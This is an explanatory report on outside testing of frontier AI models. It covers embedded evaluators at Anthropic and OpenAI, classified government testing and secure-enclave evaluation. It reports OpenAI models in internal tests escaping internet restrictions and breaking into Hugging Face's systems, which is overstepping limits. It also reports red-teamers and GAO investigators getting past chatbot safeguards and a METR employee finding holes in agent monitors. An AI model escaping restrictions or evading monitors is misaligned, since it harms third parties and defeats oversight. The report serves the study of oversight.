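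The testers had far more help than an ordinary attacker would. Anthropic gave them models with different amounts of protection, so they could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer. It also shared its list of known weaknesses and the detailed rules about forbidden content. The testers could see the score a filter gave each attempt, so they could tell whether a change had brought them closer to getting through. At critical times, the teams were in contact every day.

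Anthropic gives no numbers, such as how many attempts an attack took or how often it worked, so readers can't tell how easily a criminal would have found the same faults. The account also comes from Anthropic rather than the testers. But a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product, and the redesign suggests that at least one was substantial.

METR made the other well-documented discovery in March 2026, at Anthropic's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) and found several vulnerabilities the company didn't know about. This is an impressive result for so little work, although nobody knows what an Anthropic employee would have found in three weeks with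 no other duties.

### What evaluators can learn inside the company

METR's visit was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get access to the developer's live systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. This lets them find out things they could not learn by querying a model, such as which agents the company fails to monitor, what passwords those agents can use, and whether anyone responds to alarms.

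Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face incident to argue for this. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal tests bypassed restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A test of the final checkpoint would have come too late, as in METR's argument for early testing. Apollo adds that the danger often depends as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo was working to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had something to gain, but the point about timing still holds.

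Internal access can help outside evaluators find many more cases of misbehavior. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million sessions in a month and seriously misbehave in 100 of them. Six evaluators who each read 50 sessions a day for 20 working days can read 6,000. If they pick sessions at random, they will read 0.6 of the bad ones on average and have about a 55 percent chance of seeing none. Suppose the company's monitors have also flagged 20,000 sessions, including 80 of the bad ones. If the evaluators pick their 6,000 at random from these, they should find about 24.

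Embedded evaluators would still learn nothing about the 20 bad sessions that the monitors missed, so they also have to test the monitors, as METR did at Anthropic. They can do this by staging misconduct and checking whether the monitors flag it.

Working on site doesn't guarantee this kind of access. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

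In the same paper, Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators cover at least three areas: how the company monitors its agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models pursue the aims they should. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. If the company refused a request for information, it would have to explain why. They suggest periodic visits until continuous work is possible, with extra visits after serious incidents. They also mention unannounced visits as an option, which would make it harder for a company to make things look better beforehand.

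### Promises, an accord and a law

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access too. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, OpenAI later said that outsiders would assess its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use), its critical safeguards, its models' dangerous capabilities, and serious incidents of misalignment. Several assessments could run at once, for weeks or months.

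At the end of that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. As quoted, the pledge would let a company choose its own auditor, and "safety practices" could mean anything from live monitoring systems to written policies.

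Illinois has gone further by making audits a legal duty. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. From 2028, they must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with that section of the law, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues.

A compliance audit is narrower than a test of a model. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal obligations, and may be able to do so without querying the model. A company whose framework contains weak tests might pass by running them faithfully. The company also hires its own auditor. But SB 315 improves on the promises because a developer can't drop the audit when it becomes inconvenient.

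### What had begun by December 2026

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like METR, can publish without approval. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's work with Faculty, the part of Accenture that will supply its evaluators, was still at an early stage.

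OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could covertly work against the company. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts) for misconduct that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce will judge the quality of the tests OpenAI uses to find faults such as deception in its models. The fourth, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

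The published terms differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A few models, including an unreleased one, with selected tests and records |
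| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories that both sides know in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on unreleased models |
| What evaluators can say about removals | Whether they think each one was justified | How removals affect their conclusions | Whether removals seriously affected their conclusions |

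Transluce states that its access is "not comparable to" an employee's. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. He also notes that OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House accord and didn't mention the promise. On the published terms, he is right that Transluce's access falls short, and OpenAI offers the assessors only "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use. OpenAI can still fulfil the promise, as it and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

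Most of these assessments will finish after December 2026. Until their reports appear, the evidence for embedded work comes mainly from METR's three weeks at Anthropic and the six-day investigation at OpenAI.

### Evaluators chosen by the company they test

A developer that chooses its own evaluators can choose lenient ones. Reuters reports that experts have raised this concern about both Anthropic and OpenAI. Payment adds to the problem, because an evaluator that depends on fees from two or three developers risks losing much of its income if it offends one of them.

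The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter, signed by more than 100 people, tries to deal with this by setting five minimum conditions for embedded work, separate from those in AEF-1. To be independent, evaluators should not belong to frontier companies, do other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on the findings. A consultancy that also earns money by installing a developer's models for customers would struggle to meet this condition. The letter also calls for several evaluators with different expertise, openness about methods and terms, protection against retaliation, and the same level of access as highly privileged staff.

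Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for the computing and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce still has a reason to soften its criticism, because it will be writing its report while negotiating the larger assessment it hopes to carry out next. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

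The forum proposes funding that would continue after an unflattering report. A shared fund could provide this if every developer paid in and somebody else assigned the evaluators. Until something like it exists, readers can at least check who paid, who chose the team, and whether the evaluator has ever published something its host disliked.

Goodfire's case shows why the label "independent assessor" needs checking. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Such work may well make the models safer, and Goodfire intends to publish some of what it learns, but the work serves a different purpose from an assessment written mainly for readers outside the company.

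### Redactions and trade secrets

Days before Anthropic announced METR's access, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies feared for their trade secrets. This is a real difficulty because a fact can be both commercially valuable and important to safety. For instance, the amount of computation used to train a model would interest competitors and help an evaluator judge how capable its successor might be.

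Anthropic has since given up any veto over METR's findings. OpenAI's terms with Transluce are looser and let OpenAI request the removal of "non-public information", which could describe nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce keeps editorial control and will give the board's safety committee an unredacted version. But if Transluce finds something alarming in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, the public won't read about it in the report. That is a large gap, since one purpose of embedded work is to examine models before anyone outside can use them.

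Apollo Research has agreed not to publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The restriction makes some sense, since an engineer's casual remark may be wrong. But it could also keep a candid employee's warning out of the report if no document supports it. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has declined to attest to something.

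Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely but possible. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Other industries manage these risks with accounts that expire automatically, records of every file a visitor opens, and rooms where people can read documents but not take them away. Embedded evaluators see more secrets than remote ones, but the company can control its own offices better than a remote evaluator's laptop. It can also ask embedded evaluators not to join a competitor for a set period afterwards.

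### Six people

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners, whom regulators station inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure behind them, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

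He is right if the six are supposed to vouch for the whole company. They could usefully test a narrower claim, such as whether the monitors catch agents that try to get around their restrictions. They then have to state in the report what they left out, because readers will otherwise take "METR examined Anthropic" to mean more than it does.

Hiring more evaluators is slow because few people have the skills and developers want the same ones. METR, for example, is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers would also have to find staff to answer the evaluators' questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact person to save effort on both sides. They also expect some assessments to need several organisations to cover the necessary expertise.

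### Access and evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) names a problem that would remain even if evaluators had generous access and plenty of staff. Access alone doesn't show that a model is safe. Evaluators have to use it to run tests that the model could fail and that bear on what will happen after launch. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Embedded evaluators can reduce this problem by studying real internal use, but customers will still use the model in ways that employees never did.

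More access can make a weak assessment look stronger. An evaluator may spend three months inside a company, hold dozens of friendly interviews and report that it found no cause for concern. Readers learn little from the report unless they know which claims the evaluator tested, how many records it examined, and how likely it was to notice a fault.

The findings also need to affect what the company does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in development decisions. A developer can guard against this by agreeing beforehand which findings would delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues also propose that a named senior employee be responsible for the response, and that the company publish which recommendations it will adopt and its progress on them.

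## Testing in classified government settings

Even an evaluator who has spent months inside a company may be unable to tell whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct. Most of the people who can tell work for governments, which restrict where and with whom they may discuss the subject. A developer therefore has to bring its model to them to draw on their knowledge.

### Why the marking can require secrets

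If a model describes how to make one component of a nuclear weapon, the evaluator has to judge whether the description is correct and whether it is new. Correctness matters because a confident mistake could delay an attacker by months. Novelty matters because a model that repeats details from library books only saves the attacker reading time, which is much less serious than supplying a step that governments have kept secret for decades. A physicist without a security clearance can check the textbook parts of the answer, but not whether the secret step is right.

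The grades on a model's answers can be as sensitive as the questions. If an agency told a developer which answers were right, it would reveal classified information to everyone who had seen the answers.

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons can be "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. CITP Blog's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A model that combined the same public facts might also produce restricted text, and an evaluator who saved it on an ordinary laptop could be in legal trouble.

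Hacking tests depend less on secret knowledge, because anyone can see whether an attack on a practice machine worked. A government may still want to classify them, for example to hide which software weaknesses it knows about.

### Taking the model in and the findings out

Testers can't send classified questions to a developer's ordinary API, so a copy of the model has to be installed on computers approved for classified information, which may belong to a commercial cloud company. Testers with clearances can then query the model there without being able to copy its weights.

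This arrangement makes checkpoint drift more likely, because someone has to bring each new version into the closed system and get it running. Testers may also get the model without the filters and monitoring that the developer runs on its own servers, in which case they are not testing the full product.

Most of the developer's engineers have no security clearance, so the agency has to cut its findings down to a version they are allowed to read.

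| What the agency sends back | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|
| A yes or no on whether the model is a concern | Delay or restrict the launch, without knowing what to fix |
| The general topics that caused trouble | Search its training data and write its own tests on those topics |
| A list of warning signs in conversations | Build a filter |
| Approved example questions | Test the filter, and generate similar questions |
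| Full transcripts and marks, for cleared staff only | Understand the fault, but explain it to most colleagues only in general terms |

### Anthropic and the nuclear agency

The fullest public account of this process comes from Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024, NNSA specialists began trying to get Claude 3 Sonnet to help with nuclear weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The model ran on Top Secret Amazon Web Services servers that the Energy Department already had, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, which summarizes a WIRED article.

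Anthropic had released Claude 3 Sonnet the month before the NNSA began testing it, so this was not a pre-launch test. The pilot continued until February 2025, which gave the NNSA time to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so the public doesn't know whether the specialists learned anything useful from either model.

After a year of testing, the two sides began to build a classifier to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic describes the work in these steps:

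1. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's team.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts supplied by the NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some harmful and some harmless. This kept users' conversations away from the NNSA and classified material away from Anthropic.
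4. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts, and the NNSA checked its labels against the right ones.
5. Anthropic made changes in response and repeated the cycle.

In an unclassified test, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. The test did not measure how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons.

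### What a clean score on 80 prompts allows

Anthropic's text gives percentages rather than counts, but the counts are easy to estimate. All the errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed. If h is the harmful share of the prompts, these errors make up 0.052h of the total, and the overall error rate was 3.8 percent:

0.052h = 0.038, so h ≈ 0.73

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. If there were only slightly more than 300, about 220 were harmful and about 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones.

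The classifier raised no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, but by the 3/n rule its false alarm rate could still be as high as 3/80, or nearly 4 percent. Suppose users have a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics and another 100 about building a weapon. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. At that highest rate, it would also flag 37,500 harmless conversations, so reviewers would find one real case in about 400 alarms. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, they would find one in about 12.

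The actual false-alarm rate may be far below 4 percent, but this test can't show that. Supporting a claim that the rate is under 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. Those prompts should be fairly easy to produce, since checking that a question about reactor coursework is harmless takes less secret knowledge than checking a question about weapons.

The score may also overstate how well the classifier works because of how the team made the test. Anthropic built the classifier from the NNSA's warning signs and generated the test prompts from the NNSA's examples, so a dangerous kind of question missing from both would not have lowered the score. If the team reused the same prompts while adjusting the classifier, some of the final score comes from fitting the classifier to those prompts.

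The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of real conversations. Events in the Middle East had led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. Anthropic believes the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no error rates.

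### Doubts about the risk and the filter

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, regards Anthropic's promise as security theatre. She argues in Gault's WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan* (2025) that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Gault adds that the original nuclear science is 80 years old and that North Korea developed nuclear weapons without a chatbot's help.

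Khlaaf is right that a model can't reproduce a secret it has never seen. But Phillips hadn't seen any secrets either, and the government still classified the design he put together. A model might put together a similar design for someone who knows less physics. His case also supports the sceptics, because he did it in 1976 with a library. And building a weapon takes more than a design on paper, since it needs material that is very hard to get.

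The NNSA's findings would be the best evidence on whether Claude gives an attacker real help, but they are secret. Without them, the classifier is easiest to defend as a precaution that inconveniences harmless users little, if a second check clears most of the false alarms. It does nothing about people who use another company's model, but Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it.

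### Executive Order 14409

President Trump extended classified testing to commercial models' hacking abilities in an order on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, gives the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up two things. The Defense Department acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Department of Homeland Security acts through CISA, which defends civilian government networks.

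The first task is a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities. A model whose capabilities exceed a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn its own model's result.

The other task is to set up a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and then choose those partners together with the government. The order states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or permission before release.

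The 30 days end when the first partner gets access, not at public release. That is about the same as the 20 working days in the European code, but here it is the most the government can expect. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft had 90 days. The window also applies only to models that can hack, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers.

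The text is less clear about who sets the threshold and who applies it. It directs officials to "determine the threshold" and then gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Read strictly, the director sets the threshold and no one is assigned to apply it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the text as giving the director both jobs, which seems more likely to be the intention because few others could apply a secret threshold.

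Some lawyers doubt that the arrangement will stay voluntary in practice. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn that companies that don't take part may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. They advise developers to allow for the 30 days in their release plans and to get security clearances for staff who will work with the testers. A developer should also ask beforehand what it will get back and when.

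### The agreements with CAISI

The United States could already test models before release through CAISI's voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements differ from the order in several ways.

| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A civilian centre in the Commerce Department | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with the main decision left to the NSA's director |
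| What the tests cover | National security capabilities and risks in general | Hacking |
| Which models | Models from the five developers | Models above a secret threshold, if the developer volunteers |
| When | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before partners get access |
| Where | Agreements allow for classified environments | Benchmark is classified |

According to NIST, evaluators from across government can join CAISI's tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security. This lets CAISI, a civilian centre, draw on classified knowledge without handing the whole process to an intelligence agency.

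CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, so developers do share models before launch. But the total would count an afternoon's check the same as a two-month study, and it doesn't show how often CAISI found problems or how often developers fixed them.

CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with other language models. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the comparison used nine public benchmarks and one internal test, which required models to rewrite software tools in another programming language. Outsiders could repeat most of the comparison, so it was easier to judge than the work of TRAINS, which had not disclosed its benchmarks.

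CAISI's public reports stopped in June, within days of the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause them while the administration carried out the order. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) noted that spy agencies and the Commerce Department had disagreed in May over who should test models. Members of both parties objected to the halt. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, linked the halt to the new classified benchmark in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) and wanted CAISI to publish again where possible. In August, Khanna (2026), a House Democrat, asked the administration to justify the halt.

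### Since August 2026

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but didn't publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not, though only a few outsiders, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had seen a draft. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, criticised the secrecy, and *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies on 3 September. A week later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the document.

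The NSA has meanwhile taken a leading role. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wants access to "all" models but would not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that the White House has excluded open-weight models from the testing. This exclusion is odd because testing before release matters most for open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw later.

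Two former officials told AP that CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

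### What governments can add

Government testers know things that private evaluators cannot legally learn, including what hostile states are trying to do and which government systems would be worst to lose. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and defence. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026).

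Government agencies can also test a model against real targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reports that intelligence agencies ran Anthropic's Mythos against their own classified networks in 2026, and that it found weaknesses within hours. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one unnamed official. Senator Mark Warner made a stronger claim, saying the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems. These accounts differ, because a model can find a weakness without using it to break in, and nobody has published the results. Even so, a private evaluator with only a practice network could not have run this test.

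A classified benchmark is also unlikely to end up in anyone's training data. And government testers don't depend on developers for their income.

However, they may have other interests. The NSA uses Mythos on classified networks, so it is judging a product that it relies on. The administration has also been in open conflict with Anthropic, one of the main developers. In February 2026, it ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after a dispute over limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, as Harris and Cho describe in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In June, it reportedly put export controls on two of the company's models and lifted them 18 days later. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that giving officials a say in who gets early access could let them punish companies they disagree with. Secret criteria would make such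 punishment hard to prove or disprove.

### A standard nobody else can read

A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell during training whether its model will cross it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the criteria also aren't subject to the public comment that usually informs federal standards. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objects that a developer can decline to join the program but can't refuse the NSA's label (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026).

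Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would lose much of its value. But the government could publish the threshold for a review while keeping the test secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compares AI with encryption and computer hardware. Export rules for both have long set public limits, such as key length or processor speed, while officials kept their methods secret. For AI, the government could publish a list of abilities or an amount of training computation that would trigger a review. De Mooy admits that computation is only a rough guide, since later training can make a model more capable with little additional computation.

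De Mooy also wants the process to have a fixed end. If the 30 days passed without a decision, the developer could release the model unless the government named a legal power to stop it and gave its reasons. A developer that disagreed could appeal to a different authority, and none of these steps would reveal any test questions.

The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned about errors. If the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, nobody outside can notice a badly designed test. The sepsis model went wrong in a similar way, because Epic had chosen the definition it used to measure its own success. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the evaluations, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't take developers' money. However,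 they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably catch technical mistakes but might be slower to challenge a decision the department wanted.

Governments can publish useful findings about dangerous tests. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, released a report on covert tests of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators bypassed the safeguards of all four in less than 12 hours of testing each and assembled largely viable plans for attacks. The office withheld the prompts and methods, and did not say which system gave which answers. But it explained how it chose the systems and assigned the scenarios, published the companies' replies, and agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials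 to compare the products. These details let readers judge roughly how far to rely on the findings, even though they can't repeat the test.

The NSA disclosed much less in December, when it warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). A company that relies on encryption can learn from the warning that it should act quickly, but not which systems to replace first.

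Organisations that build on frontier models can lose them without warning, as Anthropic's customers did when it had to switch off two models in June. The hospital with the discharge-letter assistant will never see a classified test result, but such a result could still lead its supplier to delay or withdraw the model behind the assistant. The hospital could prepare by also running its own test on a second supplier's model, so that it has a replacement whose faults it already knows.

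## Testing in a secure enclave, where neither side sees the other's secrets

A government can keep both a model and its own test questions secret by keeping them in a guarded building staffed by people with security clearances. A small non-profit has no such building, and the developer won't give it the model's weights. Rajore and colleagues describe five ways to test a model on private questions, which differ mainly in whom the two sides have to trust.

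In one arrangement, the evaluator trusts the developer with its questions, and in another, the developer trusts the evaluator with its weights. In a third, both hand their secrets to a neutral host. NIST has started a programme of this kind, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which tests volunteers' models on unseen data in a sealed-off environment, beginning with image analysis. Using a neutral host requires no new technology, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* warns that developers may resist giving up control over the test.

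The other two ways need less trust. In secure multi-party computation, one computer holds the model and another holds the questions. They exchange scrambled messages to compute the answers together, and neither ever has the other's data in readable form. In a secure enclave, the model and the questions are both loaded onto one machine whose memory the hardware encrypts. Rajore and colleagues timed both methods on Llama 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and compared them with an ordinary machine.

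| Method | Time per question | Time for all 5,153 questions at that speed | Data transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine run by a trusted third party | 0.0530 seconds | 4 min 33 s | 26 GB |
| Secure enclave | 0.0535 seconds | 4 min 36 s | 26 GB |
| Secure multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | 17.6 hours | 199,000 GB |

The enclave added about 1 percent to the running time, but 18 percent for BERT-Base, a much smaller model. Secure multi-party computation took more than 230 times as long as running the test on the ordinary machine. It also required the evaluator to know the model's architecture (how its calculations fit together), which developers usually keep secret. An enclave is therefore the practical choice for a large model when the two sides trust neither each other nor a third party.

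### What the chip keeps secret

Engineers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud company. The company's staff could in theory read a customer's data while the machine works on it, or run a different program and send back made-up results. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but the machine normally decrypts the data into memory to use it, where whoever controls the machine can read it.

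Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, and anyone can use that key to check a signature. A valid signature shows that the message came from a genuine chip, unless someone has extracted the secret numbers or the manufacturer has lost control of the keys it uses to sign certificates.

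The chip creates a separate key when the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. A technician who took out the memory chips would find only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk with keys that exist only in the protected memory.

Large models run mostly on separate chips called GPUs, so the protection has to cover those too. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a protected mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes one arrangement in which the main processor decrypts the data inside its own enclave and encrypts it again for the GPU, which decrypts it in private memory. The GPU also turns off its debugging tools and performance counters, because an attacker could use them to find out what it is processing.

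### Checking what software is running

None of this helps if the software inside the enclave sends the questions to the developer. An administrator who can log in remotely could change the program after everyone has checked it. The enclave therefore needs a stripped-down operating system with no remote login, keyboard or screen, and limits on where its programs can send data. Both sides also need proof that the enclave is running this software and nothing else.

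The proof is the attestation report. METR's attestation from OpenAI was a statement by the company, but here the hardware signs. Software starts in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. Before each layer hands over control, it computes a hash of the next one, a step called measurement. The chip signs the list of hashes, and each side then checks four things before it sends any data:

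1. The signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate, so the chip is genuine.
2. The report contains a random number that the checker has just supplied, so nobody has passed off an old report as a new one.
3. Every hash matches the one the checker expects.
4. The report includes a public key that this enclave created when it started. Data encrypted with that key is readable only there.

For the third check, the two sides need to know which hash belongs to which software. Two people who build a program from the same source code normally get slightly different files, for example because each file contains the time of the build, so the hashes differ too. A reproducible build removes these differences. Anyone can then rebuild the public source code and compare hashes, and one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

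The lowest layer is an exception, because Intel and AMD don't publish the code that runs inside their processors. Both sides have to trust the chipmakers for that part. Trask and colleagues point out that this code is the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't alter it to spy on a particular one. The report also includes the code's version, so an evaluator can refuse a machine running an old version.

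### The seven steps

An enclave by itself protects a customer from a cloud company. An evaluation has two customers who also want protection from each other. In the classic version of this problem, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can agree on a short program that takes both balances, prints the name of the richer one and deletes everything. Each checks the attestation report to confirm that the enclave is running this program before sending a balance.

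Trask and colleagues apply the same idea to testing and call it double-blind evaluation. In a double-blind medical trial, neither patient nor doctor knows who gets the real drug. Here the evaluator can't see the weights and the developer can't see the questions. PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined, manages the exchange:

1. The developer collects its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator collects its questions and marking code. Both confirm that they want to go ahead.
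2. One of them starts an enclave at a cloud company and pays for it. This gives it one extra power, which is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for the signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each can supply a mock version of its model or questions, with the right format and invented contents. The other side writes and tries out its code on the mock. With a standard interface they can skip this step.
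5. Each side uploads its real model or questions, together with its code, and may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code and approves or refuses it. The software confirms that the blacked-out parts use only permitted operations.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand. They then shut it down.

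The blacked-out code is the hardest part, because nobody should approve a program they can't read. The solution is to restrict the hidden code to a list of operations, none of which can send data. This is possible because even the most secret model consists of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that anyone can look up in public software libraries. The developer wants to hide only how the model combines them, and no combination of the listed operations can send the questions out.

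The evaluator's hidden marking code needs tighter limits because its results are meant to leave the enclave. Code with access to the weights could disguise pieces of them as test results. The allow-list must prevent this, and the two sides can also cap the size of the result. A thousand answers marked only pass or fail contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is too little to help anyone steal a model.

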